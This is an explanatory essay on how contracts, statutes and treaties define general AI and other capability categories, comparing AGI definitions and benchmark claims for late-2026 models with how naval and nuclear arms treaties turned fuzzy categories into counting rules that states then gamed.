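# Legal and Contractual Definitions of General AI: How They Are Written and How They Can Be Gamed

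## What does a legal definition of a capability have to do?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. The term has no agreed legal meaning, but contracts, statutes and proposed treaties attach consequences to it and to related terms such as "general-purpose", "frontier" and "superintelligent" AI. Agreements between the AI developer OpenAI and its investor Microsoft made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a stated amount of computation to train. Each of these arrangements needs a way to determine which systems qualify, and gives somebody a reason to care whether a particular system does.

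A legal definition has to do more than explain a word, because establishing that it has been met switches a right, a duty or a payment on or off. Drink-driving law shows what this requires. Legislators care about whether alcohol has made the driver dangerous, but they need something to measure, usually the concentration of alcohol in blood or breath. People who agree about the danger can still dispute the measurement. Somebody also has to decide whether the definition has been met, first a police officer and then a court, and that decision needs a consequence, such as a fine or a driving ban.

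Laws on AI often omit some of these parts. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the EU, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. It identifies 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it. The great majority name a kind of test but give no benchmark, threshold or definition of failure, so a developer has no way of knowing whether it has passed. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's has the power to act on its findings.

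### Rules, standards and proxies

A drink-driving law can forbid people to drive while unfit through drink, or it can forbid them to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood. Lawyers call the first a standard and the second a rule. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a judge or official decides what a standard requires afterwards. The distinction doesn't depend on the amount of detail, so a rule can be a single number or forty pages long.

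The timing determines who has to do the hard thinking. To write the alcohol limit, legislators must first find out how much drink makes drivers dangerous, which takes research and argument. They can write "unfit" quickly, but then every driver, officer and judge has to work out what it means. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily find out how it applies to what they are about to do.

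A rule takes most of its work to write, while a standard takes work each time it is applied, so rules tend to be more efficient where the same question arises often. An alcohol limit for drivers, for example, governs millions of journeys. A clause about AGI in a contract between two companies may apply only once, which gives its drafters some reason to write a standard and decide later what counts as AGI. But by then both companies will know which answer benefits them financially.

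Both kinds of command appear in AI law. In the EU's AI Act, the phrase "high-impact capabilities" is a standard, and the accompanying threshold for training computation is a rule. Schwab and colleagues found some definition of general-purpose AI, or of a sub-class such as generative AI, in seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. In fifteen of those, the only test is whether a model fits a written description or produces a certain kind of content. Only the EU and South Korea also set a numerical threshold and let an authority designate a model by name.

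Rules usually rely on a proxy, which is something easy to measure that stands in for what the rule is meant to control. Blood alcohol, for example, is an imperfect proxy for dangerous driving. Some practised drinkers drive tolerably above the limit, and an exhausted novice can be dangerous after one glass. A definition is over-inclusive if it catches cases outside its purpose and under-inclusive if it misses cases within its purpose, and it can easily be both.

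Over-inclusive definitions tend to come from drafters who fear missing something. In 2017 the New York City Council set up a task force on the city's use of "automated decision systems". *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022) recounts a city agency's objection that the proposed definition might cover formulas in spreadsheets. By the end of its eighteen months, the task force had narrowed its goal from addressing how the city uses such systems to defining them.

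*Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation think-tank commentary on robot bills in the US Congress, gives a recent example of under-inclusion. The Humanoid ROBOT Act of 2025 addresses the security risk from humanoid robots made in certain countries. It defines a humanoid as having a head, torso, arms and legs, or "any configuration that resembles a human silhouette". Several manufacturers now sell robots with two arms and a wheeled base. It is unclear whether these have a human silhouette, but they can leak data or accept remote commands just as well as a robot with legs. A second bill, the GUARD Act of 2026, covers robots that move on two or four limbs. That wording is clearer, but it excludes wheeled robots and those with six legs. Both bills use body shape as a proxy for a danger that has little to do with shape.

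### Three ways across a line

The errors described so far are accidental. The problem is different when a party disadvantaged by a legal line can respond by reclassification, which means moving something across that line. There are three ways to do this.

One way to game a definition is to change the thing being classified. Chrysler designed its 2001 mini-cruiser so that US regulators would class it as a "light truck", which faced lighter environmental requirements than a "passenger car", though buyers could still use it as one. Another way is to change the measurement. Volkswagen fitted vehicles with "defeat devices" that cut emissions during testing, so the cars met the limit in the laboratory but not on the road. The third is to change the label. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research in international whaling rules.

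*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses all three examples in its study of how firms might get around the EU's AI Act. The paper focuses on what legal scholars call "avoision", which is conduct that obeys the letter of a law, defeats its purpose, and saves money. Chrysler's design fits that description well, but Volkswagen's software does not because it was unlawful, and the paper uses it only as an analogy. The difference matters for drafting because penalties can deter a firm from cheating on a test, but they don't apply to a firm that redesigns its product to fall just outside the law's wording. To address that kind of redesign, the drafter has to fix the wording.

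Relabelling is the easiest way to game a definition because nothing physical has to change. Whether it works depends largely on who decides. Several defendants have tried to use US patent law's exemption for experimental use to cover money-making activities. Yew and colleagues note that they failed, because a court looked at what they were doing as well as what they called it.

### Why a capability is harder to define than an object

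Two inspectors would find it harder to agree on whether a machine can practise law than on the length of a truck, which they can measure with a tape.

Capability is hard to define partly because it comes in degrees. Suppose a system drafts sixty usable contracts out of a hundred. Whether it "can draft contracts" depends on the pass mark, how hard the hundred were, and whether it is compared with a trainee or a partner. The drafter or a later judge must decide these things. The problem is worse for general systems. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that policymakers developed many of their tools for task-specific AI, and that those tools carry assumptions from that time. An inspector can check a program that scores loan applications because it has only one job, whereas a general system has no closed list of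 jobs to check.

A capability also depends on how people test and use the AI. The same AI may fail a task when it must answer at once and succeed when it has a search engine, an hour and clearer instructions. To say what has the capability, one must distinguish a model from a system, two terms that people often confuse. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a present-day AI model consists of its parameters, the numbers set by training, and its architecture, the arrangement of calculations that uses them. A system is the model plus everything that makes it usable, including an interface for inputs and outputs, and perhaps filters, stored documents or access to other software.

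The boundary between a model and the system built on it can decide who is liable. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case about an application called AlienChat, whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components of the system had drawn out the behaviour. Many legal texts would give a court little help in drawing that boundary. Schwab and colleagues examined 52 definitions and found eight that use the word "system" while listing properties of a model, and another eight that refer only to "AI" or "technology".

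Unlike a truck's length, an AI system's capabilities can change after the buyer signs for it. A developer can retrain a model, and a customer can connect an old one to new tools, so a system that fell short of a definition in January may meet it in June under the same name. Technology also changes after a definition is written. A column in Insurance Journal (2019) observed that a definition of AI written a decade earlier would probably have missed neural networks, the technique behind the AI systems of 2019. Some US states required every car to have a driver, which was harmless while only people could drive but later obliged companies to put a human in the driver's seat of each self-driving car they tested.

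Using training compute avoids some of these problems. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps, such as additions or multiplications, on numbers with a decimal point. (FLOPS, or FLOP/s, is a measure of speed, the number of these operations per second.) The EU's figure is 10^25 FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would take about 317 years to reach that total, while ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take less than twelve days.

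For the language models now in common use, engineers often estimate the total before training starts with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under the EU's threshold. A developer can therefore estimate from its own plans, before training, roughly where a model will fall relative to the threshold, which no test of ability allows. But compute is a proxy, so the model's capability has to be inferred from the amount of computation used to train it.

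### Regulating conduct instead

Some scholars think that drafters should mostly give up on definitions of this kind. Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, argue that there may be no right definition of robots or AI, because the technologies are so varied and change so fast that even a careful definition soon covers too much, covers too little or stops mattering. For example, a surprising number of refrigerators count as "federal interest computers" under a US cybersecurity statute from the 1980s. California's law on social media bots covers automated accounts where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. Casey and Lemley think this is broad enough that a person could count as a bot because of their smartphone. *I Smell a Bot*, a law review article on the statute, instead treats the definition as comparatively narrow and based on an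 account's outward appearance, not its software.

Casey and Lemley's main advice is to "regulate verbs, not nouns". Their model is the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, which Congress passed to target the software that ticket scalpers use. The Act restricts getting around the protections on ticketing websites, whoever or whatever does it, without defining a scalper bot. Where the law must distinguish robots from other things, Casey and Lemley would have courts decide case by case, guided by six functional criteria. They call this Turing's Razor, after the computer scientist Alan Turing, who proposed judging a machine's intelligence by its behaviour.

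Turing's Razor is what Kaplow calls a standard, and it has the usual weakness of one, which is that developers learn what it means only after acting. This hardly matters for ticket bots, because a scalper knows when he is defeating a website's defences. It matters a good deal for a duty that must be met in advance, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Legislatures already favour bans on uses and outcomes. Of the 127 prohibitions Schwab and colleagues counted in their twenty jurisdictions, 90 concern a use of AI, 13 an outcome and only 24 a capability. In their view, this delays enforcement, because an authority can test for a capability before release but can enforce a ban on a use or an outcome only after misconduct or harm has occurred.

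A law that forbids releasing a dangerous model without testing it has to specify which software it covers, because releasing software is not wrong in itself and nobody wants safety tests for every spreadsheet. By contrast, Congress could leave "bot" undefined because defeating a website's protections is wrong whatever does it. Schuett (2021), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, accepts that "AI" is a poor legal category and looks for better ones. He proposes that lawmakers start from the risk they want to reduce and define its main sources: a technical approach, an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as physically interacting with the environment.

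If there must be definitions, Casey and Lemley want them to be short-lived and written by regulators rather than legislators. That suits a statute administered by an agency, but a private contract has no agency to update its definitions. The parties can change a definition only by agreement, and once a great deal of money depends on whether the definition is met, one of them will probably prefer the old wording.

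## What could "general AI" mean in a clause that someone must apply?

Companies that want a payment to depend on AGI can borrow one of the many definitions that researchers and developers have published. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI developer Google DeepMind, reviewed nine of the best known. Their writers mostly wanted to guide research or explain a company's mission. An arbitrator applying one of these definitions would soon run into questions that its writers had left open.

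### Outperforming people at most work

The best-known wording is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter includes no test for whether a system meets this definition and names nobody to decide.

To apply it, someone would have to list the work people do for money, decide how much each kind counts, and compare the system with people on all of it. "Most" could mean most tasks, most jobs, most hours or most wages. A system that beat people at every desk job but could not lift a box might pass if the test counted wages and fail if it counted hours, because desk jobs tend to pay better. It is also unclear whether physical work counts at all. Morris and colleagues take OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 as a sign that the company did not have physical work in mind. An opposing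 lawyer would reply that plumbing is clearly valuable work.

"Outperform" needs a comparison group and a measure. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026), the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel says that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, does nothing he couldn't do himself but does it faster. Whether the model outperforms him depends on whether the measure includes speed.

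Whether a system counts as "highly autonomous" depends on how much failure the parties will tolerate. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, GPT-6 Astra can work independently for 12 hours if a 50% success rate is good enough, but for only 70 minutes if the rate must be 80%.

In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the phrase "economically valuable". She says that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation, institutions and what societies choose to reward. AI could itself change what counts as valuable. If software does a task for almost nothing, people may stop paying for it, and the work that remains "valuable" will be the work that software does badly.

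The closest thing to evidence is a handful of test scores. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a research association's review of the case for GPT-6 Astra, lists 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. Neither score measures a share of the economy's work, so each side in a dispute could hire its own labour economists to estimate that share. The two sides could also disagree about the plural "systems" in the Charter. An internal OpenAI model found a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI then used GPT-6 Astra to formalize and check it. The AGI Society does not credit Astra with the discovery, but the plural would arguably let OpenAI count both models together.

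OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a second wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson asks which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools. A contract that adopted "AGI as OpenAI defines it" would have to specify which of the two wordings it meant.

### A profit figure

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, cite a TechCrunch report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered AGI to be AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. A profit test is attractive to lawyers because companies already keep audited accounts. Hendrycks and colleagues object that profit has little to do with generality. The iPhone, for example, has generated billions of dollars but is not generally intelligent.

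The accounts might not settle the dispute either. Someone would have to decide whose profit counts, over what period, and whether to subtract the cost of training the next model. The word "can" makes this harder because it lets a party rely on forecast profits. A developer that spends all its income on larger models may lose money for years while owning a system that would be very profitable if the spending stopped.

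Whether the AI of late 2026 counts as general AI would depend on whether the clause tests mathematical reasoning or profit. In November 2026, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to settle since 1859. The same month, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a financial test that is easier to apply to a single system. The tester gives an AI $100,000 and sees whether it can turn that into $1 million over several months. Morris and colleagues think this is narrower than the Charter's wording, and worry about what a system might do if profit were its only target. Huxiu describes a small trial in which an AI ran a San Francisco shop and lost $62,000 in four months. It fell behind on the rent and approved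 staff leave too readily.

### A cognitive test battery

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". They take their list of ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on human test results. Each ability is worth 10% of the total, and a system is AGI at 100%. The abilities are divided into smaller parts. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for working out what other people know, and one each for planning and for inferring an unstated rule from feedback.

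GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got all ten points for mathematics and all ten for reading and writing, nine for general knowledge, seven for reasoning and six for hearing. It got four each for vision, working memory and retrieving stored knowledge, and three for speed. It scored zero for storing new memories, such as the name of someone met yesterday. Because the mathematics score is capped at ten, a system that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in mathematics than GPT-5.

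Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice. They also warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes the averaging for the same reason. The objection doesn't apply if a contract requires 100%, because a system can reach that only with full marks in every area, but it does apply if negotiators settle on a lower threshold.

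A bigger difficulty for a contract is that there is no official exam. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks, give sample questions and leave graders to use the best tests available at the time. They expect readers to judge whether a grader was reasonable, and accept that people may reach different scores, so in a dispute over money each party would bring its own grader.

The graders could also disagree about which aids the system may use. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition doesn't state whether prompted performance is enough, and treats it as an open question whether memory, tools and prompts are comparable across systems. Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search and very long inputs as workarounds that hide a weak memory. A developer could answer that a system that keeps good external notes does remember things, and up to ten points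 might depend on who was right. As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website listed no score for any model after GPT-5.

### Levels instead of a single line

"Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues, uses several levels instead of a single threshold. It rates a system by how well it performs compared with people and by how wide a range of tasks it covers. A general system is "Emerging" if it equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, "Competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th, "Exceptional" (originally "Virtuoso") at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it beats everyone. In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI". They thought that "Competent AGI" came closest to many earlier definitions, and that the definition in OpenAI's Charter was closer to "Exceptional AGI".

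A contract that used levels would have to name the scale as well as the level. Fortune (2024) compared Google DeepMind's levels with OpenAI's five-tier scale, which includes AI that can do the work of an organization. Google DeepMind's scale has no such level.

Morris and colleagues require a system to reach a given level on "most" cognitive tasks but, like the Charter, don't define "most". They expect the required share to be very high but decline to give a figure or list the tasks. They do say clearly that a demonstration is enough and deployment isn't required, so a developer could not delay a system being counted as AGI by keeping it off the market.

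Under their scheme it is much easier to show that a system has not reached a level than that it has. A critic only needs to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and GPT-6 Astra can't. A party that wanted to postpone a finding that AGI had been reached could keep looking for such tasks for a long time.

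Google DeepMind's later paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes testing ten mental faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. The tasks should be private, so that no system has trained on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. People would take the same tests under the same conditions, and a system's profile would show what percentage of them it beats on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues set no pass mark, illustrate the method with three hypothetical systems, and say that good tests are still scarce for several faculties.

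Negotiators could set the pass mark themselves, for instance a score above the human median on all ten faculties. They would need to define the comparison group just as carefully. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its English writing against that of literate, fluent adults. Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. For any skill that most adults never learn, the median of that sample is much easier to beat.

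### A benchmark score

A contract could avoid words like "most" and "work" by naming one test and one score. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes a series of tests called ARC-AGI, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 test gives a system small, unfamiliar games without instructions, all of which people can solve.

If the parties had agreed that 90% on ARC-AGI-3 meant AGI, they would still disagree about whether a model had reached it, because the score depends on the test software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the higher score. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize figures that the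 blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November.

They might also be arguing about the wrong thing. ARC Prize did not claim that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, and Walsh says the test covers adaptability to new problems and leaves out much of human intelligence. The foundation releases harder tests as AI improves, and ARC-AGI-3 is the third in the series. A contract would have to name one version, which would still apply after the foundation released a harder one.

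Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agrees that success on ARC-AGI does not prove AGI. He points instead to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on at the end of 2024. The AGI Society reports that the two treated success on eight of the tasks as strong evidence of generality. As of September 3, 2026, Marcus knew of no AI that had completed any of the ten.

A list of tasks looks more like the milestones in an ordinary contract, but someone still has to judge whether each task has been completed. Marcus's earlier list of five includes understanding a novel, cooking competently in an arbitrary kitchen and writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines. A user who later found a single bug could reopen the question of whether the programming task had been completed.

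### A declaration

The parties can also agree that AGI exists when a named board or panel declares it. The evidence is then a signed document. If the board belongs to a company that gains from the declaration, the other side has good reason to object, and the usual solution is an outside panel. The October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft required an independent expert panel to confirm any AGI declaration by OpenAI, according to Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026). The companies replaced this with fixed dates in April 2026.

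A panel still needs a definition to apply. If its instructions only repeat the Charter, its members have to decide what "most" and "outperform" mean. Even if the contract makes the panel's decision final, the losing party may be able to object to who sat on the panel or what evidence it saw.

### The answers for December 2026

The same few AI systems meet some of these definitions and fail others.

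| Definition | Evidence | Has any system met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam for GPT-6 Astra, but no measure of all work | Open to dispute |
| $100 billion in profit | OpenAI's adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter | No, unless a forecast counts |
| 100% on the ten-ability battery | 57% for GPT-5 in 2025, and no newer score on the project's site in August 2026 | Not shown |
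| "Emerging AGI" | Google DeepMind's rating of ChatGPT | Yes, since 2023 |
| "Competent AGI" | Very strong results in mathematics and computer use, but no agreed list of tasks | Probably, but hard to prove |
| Above the human median on all ten faculties | Profiles of hypothetical systems only | Not shown |
| 90% on ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3% or 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra | Depends on the test software |
| Eight of the ten tasks in the 2024 bet | None that Marcus knew of in early September 2026 | Not shown |
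| Confirmation by an expert panel | OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the panel in April 2026 | No |

"Probably" for "Competent AGI" is a judgement about whether GPT-6 Astra's abilities are broad enough. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. The 50th percentile of skilled adults is a modest standard compared with the FrontierMath result. But most cognitive tasks involve neither mathematics nor computer use, and a party that wanted to deny that the definition was met could point to all the tasks nobody had tested.

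### Who says AGI has arrived

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived" with GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society points out that neither stated a definition, a test or a threshold. Brockman stressed how quickly the model can work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, which is close to the Charter's focus on paid work. Huang had a commercial interest, and Huxiu notes that his post also mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia processors that had trained the model and the 400,000 more on their way.

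Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, puts the date earlier because he separates generality from level of intelligence. He told Musser that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and that the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that AGI was here. Morris and colleagues reply that a system that can attempt everything but is not reliably correct does not yet perform well enough, and they would call those models "Emerging AGI".

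The people who deny that AGI has arrived don't share a criterion either. Walsh doubts that GPT-6 Astra matches all human cognitive abilities. The AI researcher Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from much less reading, whereas today's models need the entire internet. His objection is to how the systems learn, so a high score on finished work wouldn't answer it. Goertzel says that Astra lacks a creative spark. Johnson also denies that it has reached AGI, arguing that no definition is stable enough to judge it against. That argument would rule out every other system too.

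OpenAI has been emphasizing the term "AGI" less. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) contrasts the AGI mission in the 2018 Charter with new principles that deal more with the present. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". According to Huxiu, when a reporter asked Brockman in September whether he was formally announcing that OpenAI had achieved AGI, he replied that the word no longer had any connection with the company's agreement with Microsoft.

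## How did arms treaties turn fuzzy categories into numbers?

Diplomats had to classify weapons by what they could do long before anyone tried to classify AI that way. In the twentieth century, governments that disagreed about what made a warship powerful or a missile threatening still signed treaties limiting how many each side could have. The treaties relied on counting rules, which assign each item an agreed number or category regardless of what it actually carries or can do, and so often make measurement unnecessary. Under New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, a bomber able to carry twenty nuclear weapons counted as one warhead, even when it carried none.

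### Warships by weight and gun size

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the "capital ships" of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Naval officers used the term for the battleships and battlecruisers they expected to decide a war at sea. Whether a ship could do that depended on its speed, armour, guns and crew, but the treaty's definition uses only two numbers. The official text, *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (UK Foreign Office, 1924), defines a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries a gun with a calibre above 8 inches. The treaty capped total replacement tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches.

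Even tonnage needed a definition. A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight, so it changes with whatever is on board. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, the obvious method was to weigh ships with a fixed fraction of their fuel, water, ammunition and provisions, but the United States objected. The negotiators settled on "standard displacement", the weight of the ship with its crew, ammunition and stores, ready for sea, but without fuel or reserve boiler water. This suited a navy that had to cross the Pacific, because a ship could carry more fuel without counting as heavier.

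The definition applied only to ships built later. The negotiators listed by name the existing ships that each country could keep. Britain, for example, kept the Hood, although at 41,200 tons it was well over the new limit.

The treaty gave aircraft carriers, then a recent invention, a separate allowance of 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan. It defined a carrier as a warship of more than 10,000 tons "designed for the specific and exclusive purpose of carrying aircraft", on which aircraft could both take off and land. It also capped a carrier's guns. Naval Gazing explains that this was to prevent anyone from building a battleship with a flight deck and calling it a carrier.

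Most carriers could weigh up to 27,000 tons, but each country could build two of up to 33,000 tons, and could use the hulls of capital ships it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States converted the Lexington and the Saratoga, which its navy listed at 33,000 tons each, though they weighed about 36,000. The navy justified the difference by citing a clause that let countries add up to 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack when they rebuilt existing ships.

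### What navies built next to the lines

The Washington treaty set no total limit for warships smaller than capital ships and carriers, so a navy could build as many cruisers as it could pay for, provided that each displaced no more than 10,000 tons and carried guns no larger than 8 inches. Most cruisers built during the First World War had been much smaller. After 1922, all five navies began building cruisers at or near the limit, because a rival's full-sized cruiser would outgun anything smaller.

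Designers who chose 8-inch guns and high speed within 10,000 tons had to save weight elsewhere, and some reduced the armour. The military history site Weapons and Warfare describes two early French treaty cruisers, the Duquesne and the Tourville, as virtually unprotected. The later Suffren had a narrow belt of armour 50 millimetres thick over its machinery.

The definition of an "aircraft carrier" excluded ships of 10,000 tons or less, even those that did nothing except launch and land aircraft, so they didn't count against a country's carrier allowance. By its own figures, Japan had used about two-thirds of its 81,000-ton allowance on the Akagi and the Kaga. In the late 1920s it designed a small carrier, the Ryujo, at about 8,000 tons, and began building it in 1929.

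The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed the gap while Japan was still building the Ryujo. Its new definition, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, covered any surface warship designed exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". The Ryujo, finished in 1933, therefore counted against Japan's allowance.

The new definition kept the word "exclusive", so a cruiser with a flight deck could fall outside it. The negotiators anticipated this and agreed that adding a deck would not turn a cruiser into a carrier, but that no country could fit landing decks to more than a quarter of its permitted cruiser tonnage.

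The London treaty also ended unlimited cruiser building for the United States, Britain and Japan. It divided cruisers into those with a gun above 6.1 inches (155 millimetres) and those without, and set a tonnage limit for each group. Japan could have twelve ships with the larger guns, totalling 108,400 tons, and had already built or started all twelve. It could still add ships with smaller guns, up to a total of 100,450 tons.

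Japan then designed the Mogami class, whose four ships each carried fifteen guns of exactly 155 millimetres. It declared them at 8,500 tons, well below their real weight. The designers made the mountings so that the navy could later replace them with 8-inch gun turrets, which it did in 1939 and 1940. The treaty had expired by then, so the replacement broke no rule. The treaty had classified ships by the guns they carried, and its definition did not cover guns they could accept after a few months in a dockyard.

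The London treaty exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less from its limits, whatever their armament or speed. Ships between 600 and 2,000 tons were exempt only if they had no torpedoes, no more than four guns above 3 inches, no gun above 6.1 inches and a design speed of no more than 20 knots. Japan used the 600-ton exemption to build fast torpedo boats with armament suited to a much larger ship. In 1934 one of them, the Tomozuru, capsized in a storm because it was top-heavy, and most of its crew died. The Japanese navy then had to rebuild other ships with the same fault, including the Ryujo.

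### The "heavy" missile

Nuclear negotiators had a harder job because they could not easily see what they were counting. During the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would let the other's inspectors near its missiles. Satellites could photograph a launcher, usually a concrete silo in the ground, but not the warheads inside a missile. The resulting *Interim Agreement* (1972) therefore froze the number of fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can fly from one country to the other.

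A freeze on silos would achieve little if each side could put much bigger missiles in its existing silos, so the parties also promised not to convert launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones. According to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), this prevented the Soviet Union from replacing older missiles with ones like the SS-9, then the largest and most powerful in its arsenal. But the agreement didn't define "light" or "heavy". On the day it was signed, the American delegation formally stated its regret that the Soviet side would not accept a common definition. It added that the United States would consider a missile heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service.

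In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-19 in silos built for the SS-11, the largest light missile of 1972. The new missile was far bigger and could carry six warheads. American critics called the deployment cheating. It clearly conflicted with the American statement, but the Soviet Union had never agreed to that statement.

The parties had also agreed not to increase the dimensions of a silo "significantly", which they took to mean by more than 10 to 15 percent. That left open whether a silo could grow in one dimension or two. A cylinder's volume is proportional to its depth times the square of its diameter, so increasing the diameter alone by 15 percent adds 32 percent to the volume (1.15² ≈ 1.32), and increasing the depth by 15 percent as well brings the total increase to 52 percent (1.15³ ≈ 1.52).

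The United States and the Soviet Union took the rest of the decade to agree on a definition of a heavy missile. An American draft of November 1975 still listed the heavy missile among the unresolved issues (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, *SALT Two Joint Draft Text*, 1975). The SALT II treaty of 1979 defined a heavy ICBM as one with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed when the treaty was signed (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). Throw-weight is the weight a missile can send towards its targets, including the warheads and the equipment that releases them. The treaty also limited growth in a silo's internal volume to 32 percent, whether the increase came from diameter, depth or both.

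The definition worked despite sounding circular, because both sides knew which existing missiles they were treating as light. The heaviest of these was the SS-19, which had caused the dispute. The Soviet Union therefore kept it, and the United States got a limit that prevented the next one from being larger.

### Counting by type and by test

SALT I limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so the United States and the Soviet Union had a reason to put more warheads on each one. They did this with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which are warheads that one missile can send to separate targets. SALT II tried to limit missiles with MIRVs, but an observer can't tell from above whether a silo holds a missile with one warhead or six.

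The negotiators dealt with this by counting launchers by type. An agreed statement attached to SALT II, which the clause database Law Insider reproduces, provides that once a launcher has been developed and tested for a missile with MIRVs, all launchers of that type count as MIRV launchers. A country could not escape the limit by claiming that half its silos of that type held single-warhead missiles. The treaty capped MIRVed missile launchers and air-launched ballistic missiles at 1,200 combined, of which no more than 820 could be ICBM launchers. A missile of one of these types used up as much of the allowance with one warhead as with six, so countries had little reason to deploy it with only one.

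A rule based on tests depends on what counts as a test. SALT II also capped the number of warheads on existing missile types at the largest number flight-tested by 1 May 1979. For the American Trident C-4 the recorded figure was seven, although the missile was designed for eight and the navy intended to deploy it that way. Tests before that date had released no more than seven warheads and only simulated releasing the eighth, and simulated releases counted only after that date.

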